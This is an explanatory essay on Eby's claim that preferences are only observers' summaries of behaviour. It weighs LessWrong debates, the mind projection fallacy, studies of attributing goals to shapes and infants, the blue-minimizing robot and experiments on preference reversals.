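# Whether reality has behaviours, not preferences

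## What does it mean to say that reality has behaviours, not preferences?

P.J. Eby wrote "Reality does not have preferences, it has behaviors" in 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making. People say that a friend prefers tea to coffee, that a cat prefers the warm chair, or that a company prefers low taxes. On Eby's view, the friend, the cat and the company have only behaviours, which vary with circumstances. The preference is part of an observer's picture of them, a summary of those behaviours used to predict what they will do next.

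Moral philosophers, decision theorists and economists all base theories on preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out, and some ethicists hold that satisfying preferences is the only thing good in itself. If he was right, and preferences exist only in the heads of onlookers, all these people are studying something other than what they think.

### The basic vocabulary

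A preference is a ranking of one option or outcome above another, attributed to some system. "Mia prefers tea to coffee" ranks two drinks and attributes the ranking to Mia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such a ranking is an evaluation, not a statement of fact, and that it is Mia's own, so it does not imply that tea is better. The dispute is about whether the attribution is made true by something in Mia's brain, in her conduct, or in the person describing her, so a definition should not settle that in advance.

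Behaviour is what a system does in given circumstances, described without mentioning wants or goals. For example, "On nine mornings out of ten, with tea and another drink on the table, Mia picked up the tea" describes behaviour.

A utility function represents a person's ranking of options by assigning a number u(x) to every option x, so that u(x) is at least as large as u(y) exactly when the person ranks x at least as high as y. For Mia, who prefers tea to coffee, u(tea) = 2 and u(coffee) = 1 would work as well as 70 and 3, because only the order matters. The size of the gaps between the numbers starts to matter when the options include gambles. If Mia is indifferent between a certain cup of tea and a coin toss between hot chocolate and coffee, then the utility of tea must be halfway between the other two: u(tea) = ½u(chocolate) + ½u(coffee).

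Economists once thought of utility as an amount of pleasure that determined people's preferences. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, and economists came to start with a person's ranking of options and use numbers only to represent it. So a person can have preferences without having a utility function. Suppose Mia prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. No three numbers can represent these preferences, because the number for tea would have to be larger than itself.

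On LessWrong, "map" means a mind's model of the world and "territory" means the world itself. If Mia believes there is milk in the fridge, her belief is part of her map, while what is actually in the fridge is part of the territory.

An eliminativist about something says that it doesn't exist, as nearly everyone now says of witches. A reductionist says that it exists and consists in something more basic. Physicists, for example, explained the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules, and still held that gases have a temperature. An eliminativist about preferences holds that no system has any, and that the word refers only to something in an observer's model. A reductionist holds that Mia does prefer tea, and that her preference consists in, say, a state of her brain or a pattern in her choices. Both deny that wanting is something additional to the physical facts, so it is easy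 to start by defending one position and end up defending the other.

### A failed attempt to put numbers on wants

Eby's sentence appears deep in the comments on *Post Your Utility Function*, a 2009 LessWrong post. Its author had noticed how often people on the forum reasoned as though everybody had a well-defined utility function, and had tried to find their own by introspection. They listed the things they wanted, gave each a point value, and checked the values by imagining swaps. But they found that they would not trade X for Y, or Y for X. Outcomes in the same area of life were more or less comparable, while outcomes in different areas usually were not. The author settled on some rough numbers anyway, but two months later found them completely wrong. They ended the post by inviting others to share their own attempts.

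Hardly anyone could write down their own utility function. The forum wiki's entry *Utility Functions* later cited the episode as a sign that even people with a strong interest in the idea have trouble working out what their own function is. This difficulty can be explained without Eby's view. One commenter said that he could not write down his wave function either (the quantity that describes a physical system in quantum mechanics), and that this did not show he lacked one. Another thought the problem was with utility functions, not preferences, because helping a person requires knowing some reasonably consistent rankings, which demand much less than a full set of numbers. The failed experiment is evidence against tidy preferences, or against people's ability to report them, but only weak evidence that people have no preferences.

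Eby's argument had a different source, a discussion among the commenters about what a utility function takes as its input. States of the universe seemed insufficient, since a parent may value raising a child and not just the child's existence, so one commenter proposed whole histories of the universe. That raised the question of whether people can have preferences about the universe itself or only about a model of it. Eby argued that they can only have preferences about a model, and while defending this view he came to the more radical position that preferences don't exist.

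### The thermostat and the burglar alarm

His favourite example was the thermostat, which compares a sensor's reading with a setting and switches the heating on when the reading falls short. Eby argued that if the thermostat has any preference of its own, it can only be for the reading to match the setting, a point he credited to another commenter, loqi. A candle under the sensor would satisfy that "preference" even in a freezing room. The wish for a warm room belongs to the people who made the thermostat. Eby then put human beings in the same position. Evolution shaped them as engineers shape thermostats, and an onlooker who sees purposes in a person is doing the same thing as one who sees purposes in a thermostat.

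The burglar alarm came from Vladimir Nesov, another participant, who brought it in for a purpose of his own. He wanted to show that a person's values can steer events without passing through that person's model of the world at the time. An owner installs a camera that recognises movement and, when armed, calls the police. On the night of the break-in the owner is asleep, knows nothing about the intruder and decides nothing. The alarm makes the call all the same, in line with whichever of the owner's values went into its design. (The obvious answer, which he duly got, was that the owner's model of the world had guided the decision to buy the thing.)

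Eby asked whether the burglar alarm in the example has preferences about reality or only produces outputs in response to inputs. He argued that the alarm implements values that are not its own, so if there are any preferences about burglars here, they are its maker's. In his view, human beings are no different in kind from the alarm, and their maker is natural selection. So if human preferences implement any values, they implement natural selection's. But most people would say that natural selection has no values, and in that case there are no preferences anywhere, only control systems whose inner workings correspond in some degree to their surroundings.

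The argument works only if a made thing can have no preferences except those of its maker. But a heart pumps blood whether or not anybody designed it to. If having a preference likewise depends only on how a system works, its origin doesn't matter, and we can't conclude from natural selection's lack of values that the people it produced have no preferences. Eby saw this possible reply, because he went on to ask whether an alarm would have preferences if nobody had made it and its parts had fallen together by accident. Someone who looks only at how a system works must give the same answer for that alarm as for an identical one built in a factory, but needs a definition of preference to know which answer is right.

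### Nesov's definition

Eby asked Nesov several times to define "preference". He pointed out that in ordinary usage, having a preference takes a degree of agency that few people would grant to an alarm. If Nesov wanted to say that both alarms and people have preferences, he had to explain what he meant by the word. Nesov at first replied with links to older essays on the forum and asked where Eby disagreed with them. Eby said he didn't disagree with them and asked again.

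The answer, when it came, was brief. A preference is an order on lotteries over possible worlds. A possible world here is a complete way things could go, normally with the agent included in it, and a lottery is an assignment of probabilities to such worlds. Ideally, Nesov added, expected utility fixes the order. Written out, a lottery that gives world w₁ the probability p₁, world w₂ the probability p₂ and so on has the value

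p₁u(w₁) + p₂u(w₂) + …

and one lottery ranks above another when its value is higher. The agent then looks for actions that will put the world as high in this order as possible, given what the agent knows.

In the alarm example, with invented numbers, a quiet night is worth 10 to the owner, a false alarm 8, a burglary that the police interrupt 4, and a completed burglary 0. The camera picks up movement, and the probability that a burglar caused it is p. Calling the police is then worth 4p + 8(1 − p), and not calling is worth 10(1 − p). Calling is worth more when p is greater than one third, so an agent that ranks lotteries this way, and has the power to act on that ranking, calls the police only in that case.

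The alarm contains a movement threshold set by a technician, but no worlds, probabilities or ranking of the four kinds of night. If the threshold is set well, the alarm will call in exactly the cases in which an agent with the order would have called. Eby had asked for a definition that would cover both the alarm and human beings, and Nesov's does only part of this. It says that a preference is a mathematical structure, but not what a physical system must be like for that structure to be its preference. One could require the system to represent the order internally, which would exclude the alarm and perhaps many animals. Or one could require only that the system act as if it had the order, which would include the alarm but make it hard to say why a falling stone doesn't count too.

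He still accepted Nesov's description as a useful reduction of "preference", though he wrote that it was unrelated to the common meaning, the one people feel. He saw no need to argue further about that part. He objected instead to the phrase about determining the world, saying that an agent determines only the thing it models as the world.

This is a larger concession than it sounds, because someone who agrees that a thing has a useful reduction has usually agreed that the thing exists, as with temperature. Eby could avoid this conclusion only by insisting that what Nesov reduced was never what people mean when they say they want something. Nesov had earlier dismissed most ordinary uses of these words as confusion. He claimed that his technical sense is what the word means once that confusion is removed.

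So the two men agreed that the everyday notion is muddled and that there is a respectable structure close to it. Much of their remaining disagreement was about what the word should refer to. Eby compared a related dispute in the same discussion to the old question of whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, where the answer depends on whether "sound" means waves in the air or an event in a nervous system. But I doubt that the choice of word accounts for the whole disagreement, because Eby's sentence contains more than one claim.

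### Three claims in one sentence

Part of Eby's claim is that preferences are not basic ingredients of the world. This is uncontroversial among physicalists, who hold that everything consists of physical things and their arrangements. A comment on the December 2009 LessWrong post *a test for those who propose to "extract" or "extrapolate" our preferences* states that the physical description of the world contains no preferences, wants or utility functions. Dualists, who think that minds are something over and above matter, may object. Nesov had no reason to, since his definition doesn't require a special mental substance.

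Eby often wrote as though this modest point settled everything. He said that supposing preferences exist in the territory is supernaturalism, by which he meant acting as though there were basic mental entities. That objection is fair against someone who thinks wanting is a fundamental feature of nature, like electric charge, but not against someone who thinks preferences exist as most things do, as arrangements of something else. Eby was consistent, because he said elsewhere in the discussion that the wings of an aeroplane don't exist in the territory either, since it takes a mind to carve up the world and label one part of it "wing". But then preferences are in the same position as wings, and it still matters to passengers whether an aeroplane has wings. If "not in the territory" means only "not fundamental", it gives no reason to say that human beings have kidneys but lack preferences.

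A different claim is that preferences are never about the world. Eby held that people evaluate only their own experiences, real or imagined, and deceive themselves when they think they care how things actually are. Physicalists are divided on this, and the forum's regulars mostly rejected it. Peter de Blanc (2009), in a follow-up to the discussion called *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, agreed that all the calculating happens inside a person's head but denied that it must therefore be about the future contents of that head. Someone who pictures several possible futures can rank them by how many people are alive in each, or by how many of those people have ice cream.

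Whether or not that reply succeeds, Eby's claim that preferences concern only experience is hard to reconcile with his claim, sometimes made within a few lines of it, that there are no preferences. A hedonist who thinks that everyone wants only pleasure still believes in preferences; he just thinks that they all have the same object. If no one prefers anything, then no one prefers experiences either. On the most charitable reading, Eby used "preference" in the first claim to mean whatever control mechanism the brain actually has, and was saying that this mechanism responds to its own inputs, as a thermostat responds to its sensor. But then the word does refer to something in the brain.

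Eby's remaining claim, that preferences exist only in observers' models, makes him an eliminativist. He wrote that "preference" is a label a brain attaches to a clump of observed and predicted tendencies, and that it does not describe the nature of the thing observed. This does not follow from the fact that preferences are not basic, though people often infer it from that fact, as the December 2009 comment does within a few sentences. Its reasoning is that preferences do not appear in physics, so ascribing them to a physical system is always a matter of interpretation. A later LessWrong post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, likewise treats preferences as something an observer brings to the behaviour of others. But needing interpretation to find something does not show that the interpreter put it there. A radiologist has to interpret an X-ray to find a fracture, yet the fracture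 is in the patient's leg.

Nesov suggested instead thinking of a preference as a relation between a mind and the possible states of the world. Such a relation doesn't require an observer. If Mia is taller than Tom, she is taller whether or not anyone has measured them. Eby replied that a third party has to interpret the relation. A round rock corresponds in shape to the moon, but it isn't about the moon until somebody takes it that way. He thought the same was true of preferring, and compared it to being sexy, which seems to be a quality of the person but depends on whoever is attracted to them.

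Suppose a lizard lives on an island that no observer has ever visited, and every day at noon it moves from the hot rock into the shade. Nesov can say that the lizard prefers shade, provided that its workings have the right structure. If Eby's comparison holds, the lizard merely moves, and would begin to "prefer" shade only when an observer able to model other creatures arrived and started to predict it. Physics can't settle which account is right, because the two don't differ about any movement the lizard makes or any cell in its body.

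Eby was not consistently an eliminativist. In the argument about the alarm, he also wrote that the things we call preferences are no different from variables in the alarm's controller. This is a reductionist claim, because it places preferences inside the system, where they would exist even on an empty island. When he did argue for eliminativism, he appealed to psychology. He said that brains have built-in machinery for seeing wants and purposes in whatever moves, and that people who turn this machinery on themselves mistake its output for a discovery.

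## Does our habit of seeing wants everywhere show that there are none?

Eby's case for eliminativism rested on psychology, and in particular on the brain's habit of seeing wants in whatever moves. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A brain that observes regular behaviour compresses what it has seen, and what it expects to see, into the label "it prefers X".
2. This habit is built in, and people apply the label to storms, spirits and machines as well as to other people.
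3. So the label describes the observer's model, and not the thing observed.
4. So nothing has preferences, and people who believe that they have some are applying the label to themselves.

Psychologists can test whether people habitually see wants everywhere, how early the habit starts and what triggers it. But even perfect evidence of the habit wouldn't settle whether anything really has wants. Eby thought nothing does, on the grounds that belief in preferences is a case of the "mind projection fallacy".

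### Where the fallacy comes from

The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who named the fallacy, described it in *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) as mistaking the creations of one's own imagination for real properties of nature. In his oldest example, people who knew nothing about the causes of storms, but were aware of their own will, asked who was causing a storm rather than what, and so invented gods of the weather and the sea. In another form of the error, people mistake their own ignorance for a gap in nature. Jaynes accused defenders of the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics of this, because they say that some events have no cause when they know only that nobody has found one.

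His main concern was probability. Suppose a radiation counter clicks ten times in an hour, at a steady average rate, and someone wants to know how many of the clicks came in the first quarter of an hour. The probability that there were n of them is

C(10, n) × (¼)ⁿ × (¾)¹⁰⁻ⁿ

where C(10, n) is the number of ways to pick n clicks out of ten. The average rate doesn't appear in the formula, although it is the only physical cause in the example. The total for the hour does appear, although later clicks cannot have caused earlier ones. Jaynes concluded that a probability expresses what someone can infer from the information they have, and need not correspond to any physical influence.

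LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea beyond probability in his March 2008 essay *Mind Projection Fallacy*. His example was the covers of old science fiction magazines, which often showed an alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had probably never wondered whether a creature with a different evolutionary history would find her attractive, because sexiness seemed to be a property of the woman herself, like her height. Eby's comparison between having a preference and being sexy comes from the same line of thought.

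Eby's model, though, was Yudkowsky's treatment of "possible" actions in *Possibility and Could-ness*, from June of the same year. Three apples lie on a table, and somebody says there could have been four. No arrangement of particles seems to correspond to that "could". Yudkowsky explained the word by describing a simple planning program, which has a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. The program marks a state as reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it. If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it marks Berkeley as reachable too. While it searches, it has to treat all its actions as available, even though it will carry out only one. Yudkowsky thought that human brains plan in a similar way, and that the mark feels to the person planning like a fact about the world.

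Eby wanted to do for "prefers" what Yudkowsky had done for "could". But Yudkowsky, as a reductionist, explained what choosing consists of without concluding that nobody makes choices. When a commenter suggested that deliberation might be an illusion, he replied that a choice is as real as a calculator's adding of numbers, even if the outcome could not physically have been different.

His account also uses preferences. Once the program has worked out where its actions lead, it picks the action whose outcome ranks highest in its preference ordering, and Yudkowsky recommended replacing "I could do this" with "I could do this if I wanted". The magazine cover example also relies on desires, since the artist overlooked that a woman's attractiveness to an alien depends on what the alien desires. Someone who thinks that nobody desires anything would need another explanation for the artist's mistake.

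One commenter found a physical difference that corresponds to "could". If someone wires the table to a bomb that goes off when any more weight is added, there could not be four apples on it, whereas on an ordinary table there could. So a word can reflect how people plan and still mark a real difference between two tables.

Naming the fallacy does not fill the gap in Eby's argument. *Mind Projection* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, describes the fallacy as reasoning that the world has features that we wrongly project onto it. So one has to show that the feature is missing before accusing anybody of the fallacy. Jaynes could do this for probability, because two people with different information can give the same event different probabilities and both be right. Preferences don't seem to work like that. If Tom believes that Mia prefers coffee and her sister believes that she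 prefers tea, they can't both be right, however good their reasons. Eby could answer that, if Tom is wrong, he has merely made a bad prediction about behaviour, but that would still be a mistake about Mia.

### Triangles with motives

The best-known evidence for our habit of seeing wants everywhere is a film of about two and a half minutes, described in Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They made it by moving cardboard shapes a short distance between exposures. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. In the study, 34 undergraduate women watched the film twice and were asked only to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the actions of living things, mostly people,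 though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a woman, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

Heider and Simmel's own outline of their film fits the idea that wants are a convenient summary. They used words such as "fight" and "chase" because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too complicated and too hard to understand.

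They told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people and asked specific questions about them. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive, bad-tempered, domineering or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house out of fear or to get away from the fight. Half explained the fight as two men competing for a woman. But these women had been told to see people, so their agreement is weak evidence that anybody does so unprompted. A further 44 women saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. One was about a prisoner escaping his executioner, and another was about a husband and wife quarrelling over their child.

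Later researchers have often described the effect as close to irresistible. *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019) reports that viewers of the film "almost inevitably" took the shapes for rational agents with intentions, desires and beliefs. But the women in the original experiment knew before the film began that they would have to describe it, and asking people to write down what happened encourages them to tell a story. Their answers don't show what they would have seen if they had been busy with something else. Many later researchers have also used the original film, according to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, which reports more than 3,000 citations of the 1944 study.

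It is also unclear whether the women believed what they wrote. They could see that they were watching shapes, and someone who calls a triangle a bully may be playing along, as a reader does with a character in a novel. The same problem arises in research on robots. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, distinguishes several things people might mean when they say that a robot wants to reach the door. They may believe that it literally wants to, that something non-mental about the robot makes the sentence true, or that the robot has wants only within a story. Or they may use the sentence to predict what the robot will do, without believing it.

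Few robot experiments have explicitly tried to find out which of these meanings people intend. In a conceptual paper with no new data, Datteri doubts that anyone can attribute a mental state without some commitment about what is real. But he quotes Thellman and Ziemke, who know of no evidence that such commitments affect how well people predict robots, thermostats or each other. What people mean matters because Eby's argument works only if they are deceived. If people often describe triangles and robots in terms of wants without believing the description, those cases show how useful the vocabulary is and can't be counted as errors.

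### What infants expect

Infants also seem to see movement in terms of goals, even though they can't play along with a story as a student can. Psychologists test this by measuring how long infants look at an event, since infants tend to look longer at things they did not expect.

In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995), György Gergely and colleagues repeatedly showed one-year-olds a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Then they took the barrier away. The infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it went straight across, even though they had never seen it take the straight path before. Other infants, who had first watched the same jump with the barrier out of the way, did not look longer at it afterwards.

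In *Infants Selectively Encode the Goal Object of an Actor's Reach* (1998), Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand reaching for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. From about six months, infants looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the same toy. They showed no such difference when a rod replaced the hand.

These findings support Eby's view that the habit is deeply ingrained, though infants could have learned a good deal about hands by six months. They don't show that infants attribute wants, because an infant could expect things to take the shortest available route without any idea of wanting. The infants also didn't treat all movement alike, since their expectations depended on whether there was an obstacle and whether a hand or a rod was moving.

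In a more famous study from 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants mostly reached for a shape they had seen help another up a hill, rather than one that had pushed the climber back down. When 37 laboratories repeated the experiment, in a study published in 2024, about half of the infants chose the helper, as would be expected by chance. This casts doubt on whether infants like helpful shapes, but it did not test Gergely's or Woodward's results.

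### Working back from actions to goals

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum (2009) proposed an account of what observers are doing when they attribute a goal. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, they suggested that people have a rough idea of how someone with a given goal would act, and run it in reverse. In symbols,

P(goal | action, surroundings) ∝ P(action | goal, surroundings) × P(goal)

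The left side is the probability of a goal, given what the observer has seen. It is proportional to how likely somebody with that goal would be to act this way in these surroundings, multiplied by how likely the goal was to begin with.

Suppose Mia walks down a corridor with a kettle in the room on the left and a coffee machine in the room on the right. Tom at first thinks she is equally likely to want tea or coffee. He thinks she would turn left with probability 0.9 if she wanted tea, and 0.2 if she wanted coffee, since she might get distracted. When she turns left, the probability that she wants tea rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 per cent. If the door on the right is locked, she would turn left either way, so Tom learns nothing from her turn.

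Baker and his colleagues tested the idea with animated figures that moved around obstacles towards marked places. They asked people along the way how likely each place was to be the goal, and the model's probabilities closely matched people's ratings. The model is a more exact version of Eby's claim that brains compress behaviour into wants. It describes observers, so it would apply equally well to someone watching a person or a dot on a fixed track. But doctors use the same formula to infer real illnesses from symptoms, so the fact that we infer wants this way doesn't show that there are none.

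The formula also shows how false attributions arise. The probabilities of all the explanations an observer considers must add up to one, so an observer who considers only goals will always find some goal the most probable, even when watching a leaf in the wind. An observer who also considers "the wind is blowing it" can reach the right answer by the same method.

### When a habit is evidence of error

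People see faces in clouds and in the fronts of cars, but real faces still exist. Seeing a want in something is evidence that it has one if people see wants more often in things that have them than in things that don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people see wants in 95 per cent of the things that have them and in 30 per cent of the things that don't. Then seeing a want in something should roughly triple the odds that it has one. If the two rates were equal, seeing a want would not be evidence for or against the existence of wants, just as a smoke alarm that rings all day gives nobody a reason to believe that the house is not on fire. Showing that the habit is unreliable could therefore support, at most, doubt about whether there are preferences, whereas Eby denied that there are any.

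Heider and Simmel's film doesn't show how often people see wants where there are none. If the 33 women meant what they wrote, they were wrong about the shapes, but two psychologists had moved those shapes by hand, like puppets. The viewers also didn't see agents everywhere in the film. Apart from the woman who used only geometric terms, everyone in the first group described the shapes as moving the door, never the door as moving the shapes.

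An eliminativist can reply that the same brain process leads people to see wants in both the triangle and Mia, and that everyone agrees it is mistaken about the triangle. That doesn't show it is mistaken about Mia, just as seeing a face in a cloud doesn't show that people are wrong to see one across the table. Mia also responds to changes that make no difference to the triangle. She looks for the tea if somebody moves it, whereas the triangle would still go to where the door used to be if somebody redrew the house with its door on the other side and left the triangle's movements alone.

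The case against the habit would be stronger if people attributed the same wants whatever the facts were. Heider and Simmel did not test this. They said they aimed to find out how people's interpretations depend on what they see, not whether those interpretations are correct. Still, people told different stories about the same shapes when the film was shown backwards, so the movements did affect their interpretations.

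In *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005) tested whether people's judgements of intention were correct. They found that people from different cultures could judge intentions accurately from movement alone. Other people had produced the movements on a computer after being told what to do, such as chase or court, so the judgements could be checked against those instructions. Agreement among the viewers would not have been enough to show accuracy because, as the researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued, people's shared empathy may lead them all to attribute the same wants. Shared empathy does not as easily explain why the judgements matched the instructions.

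In *Emotions and intentions are understood from biological motion across remote cultures*, members of the Kreung, a people of north-eastern Cambodia, watched Western performers shown only as moving points of light. They recognised anger, fear, happiness, sadness and pride more often than chance would allow, but not love. Whatever makes viewers' answers right in such studies is a fact about the performers, even if, as an eliminativist can say, that fact is an instruction or a pattern of movement rather than a want. The claim that these labels describe only the observer's model is therefore too strong.

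None of these experiments concerns what people believe about themselves. Students watched triangles, infants watched circles and hands, and the Kreung watched points of light. A mistake about a cardboard triangle is therefore no evidence for Eby's boldest claim, that people find preferences in themselves only because they turn the same machinery inwards. The claim could still be true, and Mia may have learnt that she likes tea in much the way her friends did.

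We would have more reason to doubt our habit of seeing wants if a better explanation of the behaviour made no mention of them. Meteorology gave us that kind of reason to doubt storm gods. Meteorologists can predict a storm from air pressure and temperature, and adding that the sky is angry doesn't improve the forecast. Jaynes did not object to imagining hidden causes, and he admired Copernicus and Darwin for doing it well. In his view, they differed from people who believed in storm gods because they treated what they had imagined as a hypothesis and were prepared to reject it. "Mia prefers tea" can be a hypothesis of this kind, and at present nobody can predict her breakfast from her neurons better than a friend who knows what she likes. Whether predictive success makes a preference real is a further question. Eby proposed instead that people, like thermostats, simply have behaviours that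 vary with circumstances. To replace preferences as meteorology replaced storm gods, this account would have to explain at least as much as preferences do.

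## If a system only carries out behaviours, what is left for a preference to explain?

In 2011 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote a series of LessWrong posts that tried to explain behaviour without preferences. He began with a machine so simple that readers could see its whole program, and then argued that people are more like it than they suppose.

### A robot that shoots at blue

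The machine in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* has a camera and a laser. It moves forward a set distance, sweeps its camera around and measures the blue in the image. If there is enough blue, it stops, fires the laser at the blue area and then continues. Anyone watching would say it wants to rid the world of blue things.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. Each time the robot enters the room, it fires at the hologram and ignores the projector, though a machine that wanted less blue in the world would destroy the projector. Next he covers the robot's camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot starts shooting at yellow things, and neither resists the lens nor corrects for it.

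Alexander calls the robot a "behavior-executor", a system that only runs its program. In his view it isn't maximising or minimising anything. One could restate its goal to fit its behaviour, perhaps as minimising whatever registers as blue in its camera, except for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, where the line passes through every known point but is useless for predicting the next one. If anyone had the goal of destroying blue things, it was whoever built the robot, perhaps to fight terrorists in blue uniforms.

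Unlike Eby's argument about the alarm, Alexander's doesn't depend on where the machine came from, because the hologram and the lens show how the robot behaves.

One reader objected that the robot does have a goal, because it is a control system like a thermostat. It reduces the number of blue objects, and its failure to destroy a hologram shows only that it can't handle that disturbance. Alexander answered that nothing in the program corresponds to the number of blue objects. The reader's standard is low, since it gives thermostats goals too, but the objection does show that failure alone can't prove a system has no goal, because people also fail to get what they want.

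Alexander also imagines giving the robot a module with human-level intelligence that can watch the robot's actions but can't read its program. The module might conclude that it is on a quest to rid the world of blue, and feel ashamed when the robot shoots at yellow things instead. The story illustrates Eby's claim about self-knowledge, because the module mistakes a summary of its own behaviour for a motive.

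The module has no control over the laser, so teaching it about projectors doesn't change what the robot does. A person who wanted the blue thing gone, and learned how projectors work, would unplug the projector. The robot is therefore a good model of people only when their knowledge doesn't affect what they do. The human cases Alexander chose seem to be of this kind.

### Dinner at six and a burning building

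When a reader asked how people can get a more accurate picture of their true preferences, Alexander replied in a later post in the series that he didn't think there were any true preferences. In his view, people have different tendencies in different situations, and a "preference" appears when somebody sorts these tendencies into categories. If he eats dinner at six every day, he can say that he prefers to eat at six, but he thought that saying this preference caused the dinners explained nothing.

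Alexander's main example was death. Most people would run out of a burning building, but very few sign up for cryonics, which means having their bodies frozen after death in the hope of being revived. Supporters of cryonics sometimes argue that people who would flee a fire must hate death, and so are insincere when they call it a natural part of life. Alexander pointed out that one could equally argue that people who don't sign up must not mind dying, and ask why they run from fires. He thought both arguments wrongly assume a single attitude to death, stored in the mind and consulted for every decision. In his account, a fire triggers fleeing, the thought of old age doesn't trigger buying cryonics, and people guess at their opinions about death from what they find themselves doing.

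A steady wish to go on living could explain both running from a fire and declining cryonics, though. Suppose that running outside raises someone's chance of survival from 10 to 99 per cent and costs nothing, while cryonics is expensive and, in their opinion, has a 1 per cent chance of working. Someone who wants to live could well run and still not pay for cryonics. Commenters added that burning hurts, which is a reason to flee even for those who don't fear death. One of them compared preferences to forces, saying that the wish to live acts more or less alone in the fire but competes with others, such as the wish to conform, in the cryonics decision.

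Alexander's other example was a sceptic who knows that there are no ghosts but is uneasy in a haunted house. Asking whether he "really" believes in ghosts assumes that his head contains a yes-or-no variable for that belief. Alexander thought it more useful to say that denying ghosts is rewarding, because it makes the man feel modern and intelligent, while standing near a creaky staircase at midnight is punishing, because it frightens him. But someone can disbelieve in ghosts and still be frightened by a noise, just as people who know that a glass floor will hold them may be afraid to step on it. The example is about belief, so if it counts against preferences, it also counts against beliefs.

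Alexander suggested keeping the word "preference" for tendencies in "reflective equilibrium", philosophers' term for the state people reach when they compare their judgements and principles and adjust them until they fit together. If someone smokes every morning but, after thinking it over, wishes he didn't, then on this proposal he has a tendency to smoke but no preference for smoking.

In all of Alexander's examples, the person faces different options or has different things to fear, so the differences in behaviour are compatible with a stable preference. To show that there is no stable preference, one would have to offer the same person the same options twice and get incompatible answers.

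### Two bets, two rankings

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, did this with pairs of bets. In one pair, a safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. A long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost the same:

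0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

In one experiment, 173 students were shown pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and chose which bet they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone with a single ranking should ask more for the bet they chose. But 127 of the students asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

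The students didn't seem indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and those who later contradicted themselves felt as strongly as those who didn't. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. They gave each answer three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the third time. Most still made reversals.

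In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the test at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game and players bought their own chips. The 44 people who completed it included seven casino dealers and a sheep rancher. The percentages for students below are calculated from the proportions the psychologists reported.

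| Who took part | Chose the safe bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino players, real bets, selling prices | 81% | 10% |

The casino players also faced bets they could expect to lose. This tested whether people ask high prices for long shots simply because they enjoy playing them. If so, they should not pay much to avoid an unfavourable long shot. But when players had chosen the long shot over the safer bet, they later paid more to avoid it than to avoid the safer bet 76 per cent of the time. This result is less secure, because the analysis left out 182 of the 530 pairs of answers about unfavourable bets, mostly because the player had treated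 one bet in the pair as worth having and the other as worth avoiding.

According to Loomes and Pogrebna, economists learned of the effect from David Grether and Charles Plott. Grether and Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the psychologists' findings as applied to economics, but the reversals persisted when they paid people according to their answers. They concluded that the results, taken at face value, suggest that no principle of optimisation lies behind even the simplest human choices. Alexander later wrote something similar about his robot. Half a century after the effect's discovery, Li and Loomes noted that researchers had replicated it many times.

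### Could it all be mistakes?

Someone might have a single ranking and make mistakes in reporting it. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this idea with a simple model. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet. Suppose that people misreport their ranking with one fixed probability when they choose and another when they name prices. Four combinations of answers are possible:

- a is the share of cases in which people choose the safe bet and price it higher.
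- b is the share in which they choose the safe bet and price the long shot higher.
- c is the share in which they choose the long shot and price the safe bet higher.
- d is the share in which they choose the long shot and price it higher.

The two error rates then cancel out, leaving

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) ÷ (a + d − b − c)

The left side is at most ¼, which it reaches when p is ½. In the first experiment, a was 0.085, b was 0.425, c was 0.031 and d was 0.459, so the right side is about 0.29. The other two experiments with students also gave values above ¼. No value of p fits, so random mistakes of this kind can't have produced the results.

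Mistakes could be lopsided, however. Hardly anyone would ask more than $4 for the safe bet, since that is the most it can pay, whereas a careless price for the long shot can go as high as $16. Pricing errors would then tend to raise the price of the long shot, even for someone who consistently preferred the safe bet. Some economists explain preference reversals this way.

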